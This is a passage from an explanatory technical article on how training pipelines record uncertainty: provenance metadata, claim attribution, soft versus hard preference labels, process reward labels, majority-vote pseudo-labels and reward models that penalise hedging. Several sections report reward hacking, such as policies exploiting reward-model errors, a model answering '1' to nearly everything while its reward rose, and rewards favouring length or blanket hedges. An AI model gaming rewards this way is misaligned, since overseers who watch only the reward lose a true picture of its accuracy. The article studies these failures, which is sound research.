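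A status field with two values, "provisional" and "settled", would be even coarser than the rounded scores, but placing it after the document may overcome this limitation. When Fan and colleagues put the rounded score there and trained the model to predict it, the model matched 100-billion-token performance after 80 billion tokens. A status label at the end would similarly make the model work out from the text how well supported a claim is. However, both teams measured only learning speed and general test scores, so their results don't show whether a model would treat a claim labelled "provisional" as less certain.

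Metadata can also do harm. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata became worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. A model that relies on status labels in training might likewise become worse at judging unlabelled claims in use. In news text, though, *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping provenance during pretraining gave a "modest but consistent" benefit beyond that of adding the same metadata only at the time of use. The test used questions whose right answer depends on the place, and the web address probably helped because it often reveals the country and the outlet.

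Developers of large models have adopted this method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers added a line to the start of each training example giving its content type, language, domain and source. None of these fields shows whether a claim is provisional or settled. The abstract on drug X and a paper on the boiling point of water would both be labeled "Paper".

### Recording who made the claim

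In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the sentences in training documents. A source label alone would leave "Drug X lowers relapse" in the text as a plain statement. Their "Scientist AI" is a design for a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Before training, a step called *epistemic contextualization* converts every source into one of two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that someone claimed something, with the source, venue and time. A *factual observation* states something directly, and the design allows it only for measurements, the output of completed computations, and proven statements. When in doubt, the converter should choose the communication act.

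Plain factual form also expresses hypotheses whose probability the system has to estimate. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the society stated this in 2025 is true, but the claim itself becomes a hypothesis, which should end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Here is the same conversion for drug X, with invented dates and counts.

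| Source | Converted form | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract | The trial's authors wrote in a journal abstract in March 2026: "In a trial of 60 patients, drug X may lower relapse". | Communication act |
| The announcement | The hospital's press office announced in April 2026: "Drug X lowers relapse". | Communication act |
| One of the forty pages | A health website published in April 2026: "Drug X lowers relapse". | Communication act |
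| The trial's own data | Of the 30 patients who took drug X, 8 relapsed within a year. | Factual observation |
| None | Drug X lowers relapse. | Hypothesis to estimate |

The conversion keeps "may" as part of what the researchers wrote and doesn't turn the press office's "lowers" into a fact. The last row needs care in a real database because "Drug X lowers relapse" has the same form as a measurement or a theorem. A program that treated the hypotheses as observations would bring back the mistake the conversion was meant to prevent.

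Changing the sentences is only half of the proposal. The system also has to reason from the records to the hypothesis, and the target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the evidence. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | drug works) / P(evidence | drug doesn't work).

With the earlier figures for drug trials, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a positive trial multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which gives 16 to 9, or 64% as before. If the websites copy whatever the hospital announces, their forty pages are equally likely whether or not the drug works, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 64%. A system that missed the copying and counted each page as independent evidence with a factor of only 1.2 would multiply the odds by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, and raise the probability to 99.96%. The source and date in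 each record make it possible to detect the copying, but the system still has to infer it.

Bengio and colleagues add a rule so that the system estimates whether a claim is true and doesn't just learn what people tend to write. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed x, the training procedure must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. The system then has to give a probability to "Drug X lowers relapse" each time it tries to explain why the press office made that claim.

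This rule distinguishes the proposal from a disclaimer. Slocum and colleagues' models learned false claims from documents that were labeled as false, whether or not the documents attributed the claims to anyone. If developers only rewrote their corpus as "someone claimed x" and then trained a model in the usual way, the model might well learn x.

The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, so it leaves open how a converter would recognise a measurement. The count of 8 relapses could be a factual observation if it came from the trial's data file, but the same number in a newspaper is a claim. Bengio and colleagues accept that conversion will introduce some errors, and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where those errors could matter. They exclude deliberate manipulation of the data from their analysis.

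They also answer several objections, including that the conversion forces designers to decide whether contested claims, such as moral ones, can be true or false. They reply that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false whatever one thinks about morality. This settles how to store the claim but not whether the claim is true, and they don't guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truth.

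A more serious objection for a training pipeline is that nearly everything outside mathematics and formal science would become a communication act. The system would rarely see plain factual sentences about subjects such as history, and might not learn what they mean there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the rule about "x is true" gives the system practice with such sentences in every field, and that a fact usually explains many people's statements more simply than separate causes would. If a drug works, that one fact helps explain what doctors, patients and later trials report. But a popular error also has a simple explanation, which is that people copied it. The reply depends on data that can distinguish facts from copied errors, such as the results of a second trial. Bengio and colleagues describe these points as assumptions that need empirical support.

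One objection is that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible and data are limited. They reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that until then the system should use safety margins and abstain when its uncertainty is large.

They suggest tests that developers could also run on an ordinary model. One compares pairs of statements that differ only in form, such as "The hospital announced that drug X lowers relapse" and "Drug X lowers relapse". A model trained on the announcement should assign the first a probability near 100% and, under the earlier assumptions, the second a probability near 64%. If it assigns both near 100%, it has treated the announcement as proof. Other tests reword or translate the claim, or pair it with its negation. The probabilities of "Drug X lowers relapse" and "Drug X does not lower relapse" should add up to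 100%.

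## Recording doubt in labels and reward models

Suppose that ten annotators compare two answers about drug X, and seven of them prefer answer A to answer B. A pipeline can store this vote as a hard label of 1, meaning "A is better", or as a soft label of 0.7. The usual training loss for such labels is the cross-entropy,

L = −[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)],

where c is the label and p is the probability that the model gives to "A is better". With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. With the soft label, it is lowest when p is 0.7. A model that raises p from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers its loss from 0.36 to 0.05 under the hard label, but increases it from 0.61 to 0.93 under the soft one. The majority label therefore trains the model to be as sure about a 7–3 split as about a unanimous vote.

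### What a reward model keeps of a split vote

A reward model has to turn these comparisons into a score for each answer. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the answers scores r_A and r_B and sets

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For this probability to be 0.7, the margin r_A − r_B has to be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 9–1 vote would give a margin of 2.20. A hard label sets the target probability to 1, which no finite margin can reach, so the margin tends to grow until training stops.

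When seven of ten people prefer answer A to answer B, the three dissenting votes are reflected only in a smaller margin between the two answers' scores. The same margin could result if all ten people see a slight difference and sometimes misjudge it, or if seven strongly prefer A and three strongly prefer B. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores one answer at a time, and A's score alone doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

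### Predicting a mean and a spread

Some researchers instead train reward models to predict two numbers for each answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s, or spread. They assume that the value people place on an answer follows a normal distribution, which is wider for answers that divide opinion. The predicted vote is then

P(A preferred) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

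Pairwise votes can't determine both the mean and the spread. A gap of 0.52 between the means with a combined spread of 1 (the square root in the formula) predicts that 70% of people will prefer A, and so does a gap of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. More generally, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that predicted votes stay the same if every mean and every spread is multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to every mean. The proof doesn't settle whether votes could still show which answers are more contested than others. But a model trained only on votes predicted means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information beyond the means.

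Their remedy is to label each answer against two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which they call anchors. This roughly sorts answers into bad, normal and good. If an answer clears the lower threshold with probability Φ(z₁) and the higher one with probability Φ(z₂), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer with an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second has z-values of 1 and −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the z-values are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives the same mean but a spread of 2. A single threshold would give one equation for two unknowns, so it couldn't determine both the mean and the spread.

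Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every answer with the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained reward models on datasets with several votes per comparison and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. These are the results for 8-billion-parameter models on two of the datasets.

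| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: Brier score | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.141 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 87.1% | 0.130 |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 88.2% | 0.119 |
| Two anchors, Skywork | 82.9% | 0.151 | 88.0% | 0.129 |
| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 0.164 | 88.8% | 0.117 |
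| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 0.158 | 87.6% | 0.132 |

Anchors clearly helped on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 only one of the three anchored models beat the model without anchors. On a second benchmark, the anchored models trained on MultiPref were less than one percentage point more accurate than the soft-label Bradley-Terry model. Soft labels didn't always beat majority labels on accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 58.6% accuracy with majority labels and 44.7% with soft labels, although soft labels gave the better Brier score (0.264 against 0.310).

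Some of the gain from anchors may come from the models that supplied the labels. Skywork's accuracy on RewardBench was 93.1%, and none of the comparison models received labels from it. Each scorer also gave each answer only one score, so the anchors contain no direct information about how much people disagree. A simulation in which the anchor labels came from known true values supports the mathematical argument better. In that simulation, the anchored model recovered both the mean and the spread, while models trained only on votes did not.

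Fang and colleagues also tested the reward models in *best-of-N selection*, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A small Llama model wrote up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and a larger reward model judged the choices in place of people. The anchored models consistently made the best choices. Selection improved further when they ranked answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. The 16th percentile is about r − s, the mean minus the spread. An answer with mean 1.0 and spread 1.5 scores −0.5, so it ranks below one with mean 0.8 and spread 0.3, which scores 0.5.

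The labels mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection, where the three models without anchors had done about equally well. The Llama model soon gave worse answers when trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry model or the unanchored model with a spread, because it learned to exploit their errors. Training with the anchored models stayed stable. Fang and colleagues don't report the same rapid decline for the soft-label Bradley-Terry model, which differed from the majority-label one only in its labels. This suggests that soft labels can help even when the reward model can represent a split only as a smaller margin. However, this is one experiment with a small model, and the team used another reward model to judge the answers.

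### When there are only a few votes

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the split itself is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one right answer. To test this, they trained small classifiers on three datasets, using either soft labels, which preserve the split, or majority labels. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, which is zero when the two match exactly.

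Soft labels reduced this divergence by 13% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another (100 annotators per item), 16% on politeness ratings (about seven per item) and 32% on ambiguous photographs (about 50 per item). The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but that figure is for the photographs alone. Some reduction is expected because training on soft labels minimises the divergence directly, so the accuracy results are more informative. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence dataset and barely changed on the other two, so soft labels did not measurably reduce accuracy.

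The argument that the split among annotators is the correct target is stronger for politeness than for facts. If three of ten annotators say that an abstract reports no benefit from drug X, they may have misread it. Even for politeness, a few votes are a poor estimate of what people in general think. If 70% of all possible annotators would choose A, a panel of five will produce a majority for B about 16% of the time. Such a panel also can't produce a soft label of 0.7, because five votes allow only steps of 0.2.

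Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that hard labels can work better in this situation if each label is one person's vote. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each with many human votes. They showed the model one vote at a time instead of a soft label. For a photograph with seven votes for "cat" and three for "dog", the model would see the label "cat" in seven passes through the data and "dog" in three.

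The average loss is the same as with a soft label of 0.7, but the individual updates are noisier. The extra variance in the loss gradient, measured at the model's outputs, is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of votes for label k. This is 0.42 for a 7–3 split and zero for a unanimous vote, so the noise falls mostly on contested photographs. This noise may keep the model from fitting an unreliable vote share too closely. The gains were larger for photographs where the few votes differed more from the full set, but this relationship was weak.

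Gheibi and Ghazizadeh scored each model by its cross-entropy against the full set of votes, where lower is better. With five votes per photograph, soft labels scored 0.586 and individual votes scored between 0.556 and 0.565. With ten votes, soft labels scored 0.579 and individual votes scored between 0.537 and 0.549. Individual votes scored better in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of presenting them and four numbers of votes from 5 to 50. With the full set of votes, the two approaches tied at about 0.51.

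The evidence comes from only one image dataset and five training runs per setting, and no comparison stays significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft labels also scored worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

The majority label did badly, scoring 0.728 even when based on all the votes. Drawing one vote per photograph and keeping it for all 50 passes also did badly, scoring 0.669, compared with 0.503 when the team drew a new vote for every pass. A pipeline should therefore store the vote counts, here 7 and 3. Developers can later use them to compute a soft label or a majority label, or train on the individual votes.

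### Labels that a model estimates

Many labels are generated automatically. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which helps catch errors in mathematical reasoning. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so developers often use a model to estimate the labels. The model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known correct answer. If three of eight do, the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, because the usual rule counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds.

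A soft label of 0.375 here estimates how often this particular model can solve the problem from that step, not the probability that the step is correct. A correct first step in a hard problem may have a low value. With only eight continuations, the estimate also has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

The hard label comes closer to showing whether the step is right, but it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step. All eight continuations will then fail in 43% of cases, giving the correct step a label of 0. If the model reaches the right answer 5% of the time from a wrong step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 34% of cases, giving the wrong step a label of 1.

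In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared soft and hard labels. They used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Models trained on either kind of label got an F1 score of 40.2 out of 100, which combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. A model trained on a smaller set of human labels scored 56.5.

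The team then had a model with 72 billion parameters check every step. They kept only the solutions where its verdict and the estimated labels agreed on where the error was, which cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million. After this filtering, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones. Requiring more than one success out of eight for a hard label of 1 made the results worse.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why hard labels did better than soft ones after filtering. A step is either right or wrong, so low soft labels on correct steps make it harder for the model to distinguish them from wrong steps. A soft label based on eight continuations is also only a crude estimate. They believe that noise in both kinds of label hid the difference before filtering. Filtering probably helped the hard labels more because it could remove a wrong step that was labelled 1 after a lucky continuation,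 whereas a correct step with a soft label of 0.375 would keep that label.

Their final model with 7 billion parameters, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It did much better than earlier models on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, finding the error in 53.9% of them, averaged over four sets of problems. A model the team trained on an older dataset of unfiltered estimated labels found the error in 3.8%.

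The meaning of the labels also affects how developers should combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. With estimated labels, using only the last step's score worked best, because each score already predicts whether the solution will succeed. With labels from people or from a judging model, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better.

Later methods try to remove particular errors from the estimates. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first addresses continuations that succeed only because the model corrects the earlier mistake. A judging model finds these continuations, and the program counts them as failures for the step in question. If three of eight continuations succeed and all three are of this kind, the step's hard label changes from 1 to 0. In one setting, this raised the labels' F1 score against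 human judgements from 0.521 to 0.685.

Xie and colleagues then train a process reward model on the corrected labels and use it to revise them. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, so a hard 1 can become a soft 0.4. They repeat this for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the revisions. In one test solution, a step treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The original model gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8. This method can turn a model's own mistakes into labels. But once the first correction has removed much of the noise, Xie and colleagues expect the label to be wrong more often than the model when the two strongly disagree. The improvement in every round supports this,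 at least for the small mathematical models they tested.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the ability of the model that writes the continuations. It divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If the model solves a question half the time, a step with three successes out of eight gets 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. If the model solves the question only three times in eight, the same step gets 1, because the low rate reflects a hard question rather than a bad step.

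They use these soft labels only for the two steps before the first estimated error, and hard labels elsewhere. Models can often recover from a mistake, so the estimates tend to place the first error slightly too late, which makes the labels just before that point the most doubtful. Using only hard or only soft labels worked less well. Their best model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench without a larger model to check the steps, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. This was well below the Qwen team's 73.5, which relied on a much larger dataset and a 72-billion-parameter judge.

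*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the soft labels but generates more continuations for uncertain steps. Steps with success rates between 40 and 60% get about 20 continuations, and steps below 20% or above 80% get about seven. This makes the estimates more precise for the uncertain steps, where precision matters most, but a label still describes what one model can do from that step. When the resulting reward model guided a small Llama model's search for solutions, average accuracy on four tests was 24.7%, compared with 21.3% for a reward model trained on human labels. The two reward models learned from different solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that soft labels caused the gain.

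### Training on a model's own majority answer

All of these methods need to know the right final answer. *TTRL* (2025), whose title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, describes a way to train without one. The model answers the same question N times, and a program takes the most common answer as a *pseudo-label*, a label that stands in for the unknown right answer. In the notation of *TTVS* (2026), which builds on the method, the pseudo-label and the reward for answer aᵢ are

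y* = the answer a with the largest Σ I(aᵢ = a), and rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, otherwise 0,

where I is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false. Reinforcement learning then makes the majority answer more likely.

*TTRL* found that the trained model could become more accurate than the majority vote it learned from, and that it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true answers to the same questions. This is plausible because a wrong pseudo-label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 5, and ten attempts give 7 three times, 5 twice and five other answers once each. The pseudo-label is 7, which wrongly rewards three attempts and wrongly denies a reward to two. The other five attempts are wrong and correctly get no reward.

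*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The first is having too few samples, so that the most common answer in the sample isn't the model's most likely answer, and taking more samples helps. The second is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise, the majority of 5 attempts is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time. Ten samples from one model reflect the same training and misconceptions, while ten human annotators can at least make different mistakes.

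Training can then strengthen the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common, which gives it an even larger majority in the next round. It also found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the method is least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

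*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on its own majority answers to mathematics problems, and it ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

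*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause such collapses. A model trained on majority answers improved at first and then quickly got worse. When the researchers left out the wrong pseudo-labels, training became stable. Identifying the wrong ones requires the true answers, so this isn't a remedy in itself, but it shows that a pipeline could gain a lot from obtaining true answers for a well-chosen part of the questions. Pseudo-label accuracy had been falling steadily before the collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise criticises earlier work for treating wrong majorities as a fixed property of the data rather than something that develops during training. Checking the pseudo-labels only before training starts is therefore not enough.

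The reward also discards the size of the majority. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the weight on an answer depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that each rewarded answer gets the weight

√((1 − f) / f),

where f is the share of answers that got the reward. With a majority of seven in ten, each of the seven gets a weight of 0.65. If the most common answer has only three votes in ten, each of the three gets 1.53. The total is about 4.6 in both cases, so three scattered votes for an answer can push the model towards it as strongly as seven. The proposed remedy is to reward an answer only when the votes are concentrated on it and it has a clear lead. Otherwise, the method rewards nothing and learns only from answers that are probably wrong.

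This prevents training on weak majorities, but it can't detect a strong majority that is wrong. The model that answered "1" to almost everything would have passed any test of agreement. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most other methods still depend on how often an answer occurs, so they have the same problem. It also looks at questions with several right answers, where a majority label penalises every right answer except the most common one.

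*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to expose a false majority by taking a second vote from a copy of the model that has partly unlearned its usual answers. It picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of the two vote shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁). A wrong answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17, while a right answer with 30% of both scores 0.30 and is chosen over it. Simply pooling the two models' votes did worse than an ordinary majority vote on a set of mathematics problems (64.7% against 78.7%). Both votes come from versions of one model, so a misconception that survives the unlearning can still win.

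*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from outside the model by using a tool to check the model's attempts. Attempts that pass count for more in the vote, so the vote can reject a wrong answer even when most attempts agree on it. This works where a tool can run the calculation, as in much of mathematics.

No tool can check whether drug X lowers relapse. A model that has read forty pages saying it does may answer "yes" nine times out of ten, and training on the majority answer would remove the tenth. The nine "yes" answers measure how consistently the model repeats what it read. A pipeline that keeps them should record them as a measure of consistency, with the model's name and the date, and leave the claim marked as provisional.

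## Checking whether the reward penalises tentative wording

If the reward falls whenever an answer contains "may", reinforcement learning will remove hedges, even from claims labelled as provisional. Developers can check for this before training by writing the same answer with and without a hedge and comparing the two scores.

### Four versions of an answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran this check on five reward models. For each question they took a correct and a wrong answer and worded each in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that if a reward model is capable of the task, its scores r should follow the order

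r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

The questions came from four benchmarks of school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The second column of the table below shows how often each model scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one, as a range across the benchmarks. Accuracy is how often a model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when only the correct answer is hedged, before and after a repair to the model.

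| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scores above direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

On average, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Training on those scores would teach a model that a confident wrong answer usually gets a higher reward than a hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already low. In a separate test on school mathematics, DeBERTa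 picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

The proposed order suits questions with settled answers, such as the boiling point of water, where a hedge can only express the speaker's own doubt and the direct version should score higher. But while the evidence on drug X is one trial of 60 patients, "Drug X may lower relapse" is accurate and "Drug X lowers relapse" is an overclaim, so the hedged version should score higher. Developers who keep status records could build test pairs of both kinds. A reward model that always scores the direct version higher would pass the test on water but fail the one on drug X.

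### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues repaired the models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activation h, and computes the score from that. They averaged the activations of many hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then replaced each activation with

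h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h points in the hedging direction. With α at 1, this removes that component completely.

A toy example shows the effect. Each answer has a quality rating and a hedge value, which is 1 if the answer contains a hedge and 0 otherwise. The score is the quality rating minus 1.5 times the hedge value.

| Answer | Activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
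| Correct, direct | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, hedged | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong, direct | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, hedged | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

Before the repair, the direct wrong answer scores higher than the hedged correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers score higher than both wrong ones, but hedging no longer affects the score, so the model also stops favouring a direct correct answer over a hedged one.

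The real models also lost part of that preference. On questions where the four newer models had ranked the plain answers correctly, they scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 85 to 100% of cases before the repair and 56 to 77% after it, depending on the model and benchmark. On questions where they had ranked the plain answers wrongly, they usually scored the hedged version higher after the repair. The remaining preference therefore depended partly on whether the reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly, which is more than the toy example would predict.

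The repair changed the four newer models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.6 points. It also affected wording beyond the one hedge used to build it. Where the original and repaired models chose different answers, a language model judge rated the repaired models' choices as expressing more uncertainty. But Fein and colleagues did not test whether a language model trained on the repaired scores hedges any better. The repair was also built on "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses a speaker's doubt, and it may not work as well on the "may" in the drug X abstract, which reports the state of the evidence.

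Removing too much can also destroy useful information. Leng and colleagues (2025) appended confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how the reward changed. Fein and colleagues adapted this test by appending "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recording which rating the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that rating with whether the model had originally picked the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions for the three ratings raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to about zero for all three Skywork models. Anyone using this repair therefore has to tune α for each reward model.

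### The bias in preference data

The penalty probably comes from the human comparisons that reward models learn from. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced it there in *Relying on the Unreliable*, using models from 2023 and earlier. They counted hedges, which they call weakeners, and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version finetuned on examples produced more weakeners than strengtheners. The version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback produced more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

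Zhou and colleagues then looked at four comparison datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators chose plain statements slightly more often than either tentative or confident ones.

These counts could reflect annotators rejecting wrong answers rather than disliking hedges. People and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, so hedged answers are more often wrong. In the same paper's tests of chatbots, 32% of answers with weakeners were correct, against 53% of those with strengtheners. A reward model trained on such data could learn to associate hedges with bad answers. Differences in correctness can't explain the score difference in Fein's pairs, because the answer stays the same and only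 the wording changes.

The reward model trained on these datasets was far more one-sided than the data. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners would mean that people choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the annotators preferred plain wording by only about nine percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the test, since the openings contained no answer and reward models are rarely trained on such fragments.

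This was the DeBERTa model that lost 9.4 points in the 2026 tests. The newer models lost more than twice as much, so the problem has persisted beyond the datasets in which Zhou and colleagues found it. They suggested training annotators to notice the bias, adding more hedged examples, or swapping some of the labels, but warned that swapping could introduce new biases. Adding pairs that differ only in the hedge would be more targeted. The labels would favour "may" for provisional claims and the plain statement for settled ones, which would also stop the reward model from using the hedge alone to score quality.

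### Claim extraction that drops the hedge

Developers can avoid relying on human preferences by rewarding factual accuracy directly. VeriScore, a common method, uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and scores the answer by the share of claims the evidence supports. The instructions for splitting determine whether a hedge affects the score.

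*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for its claim extractor. For language such as "may be" or "could be", the extractor should "extract the factual association, typical usage, or commonly reported function" if documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports support it, and leave out pure speculation. It should also extract claims exactly as stated, so it might sometimes keep the "may".

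Take two answers about drug X:

- Hedged: "Drug X is a tablet. It may lower relapse."
- Flat: "Drug X is a tablet. It lowers relapse."

If the extractor takes the association from the hedged answer, both answers yield the claims "Drug X is a tablet" and "Drug X lowers relapse". The search finds the hospital's announcement, which supports the second claim, and both answers score 2 out of 2. If it instead finds a large trial that showed no benefit, both score 1 out of 2. Because the scores are equal in either case, this reward gives a model no reason to keep the hedge, and any other pressure, such as a reward for short answers, can remove it.

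An extractor that skips hedged claims creates the opposite problem. For the large trial with no benefit, the hedged answer would then score 1 out of 1 and the unhedged one 1 out of 2. A model could put "may" in front of every guess and never lose a point. To avoid both problems, the extractor has to keep the hedge, and the grader has to compare it with the strength of the evidence. Based on the abstract, the grader would accept "Drug X may lower relapse" but not "Drug X lowers relapse".

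Chen and colleagues used these instructions for a VeriScore reward that they trained as a comparison. In their own method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, a language model reads the whole answer beside the retrieved documents, without extracting claims, and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Training with this reward cut the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for VeriScore training, and the model kept its general abilities.

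The binary reward can still let an overclaim through. Its instructions reserve 0 for clear contradictions, such as a wrong date, and give 1 to information that goes beyond the documents without contradicting them. "Drug X lowers relapse" goes beyond an abstract that says "may lower relapse", but doesn't contradict it, so the unhedged claim would probably get a 1. The reported error rates can't show how often this happened, because Chen and colleagues used the extraction instructions to measure them too. A false claim would generally count the same with or without a hedge.

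### What factuality rewards ended up rewarding

Models do find such gaps in a reward. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce any of the five published methods they tried for training models to be factually accurate. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, no method substantially improved on the untrained model. The rewards had favoured length, format or brevity.

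One method, FactGRPO, bases most of its reward on

S / (1 + T),

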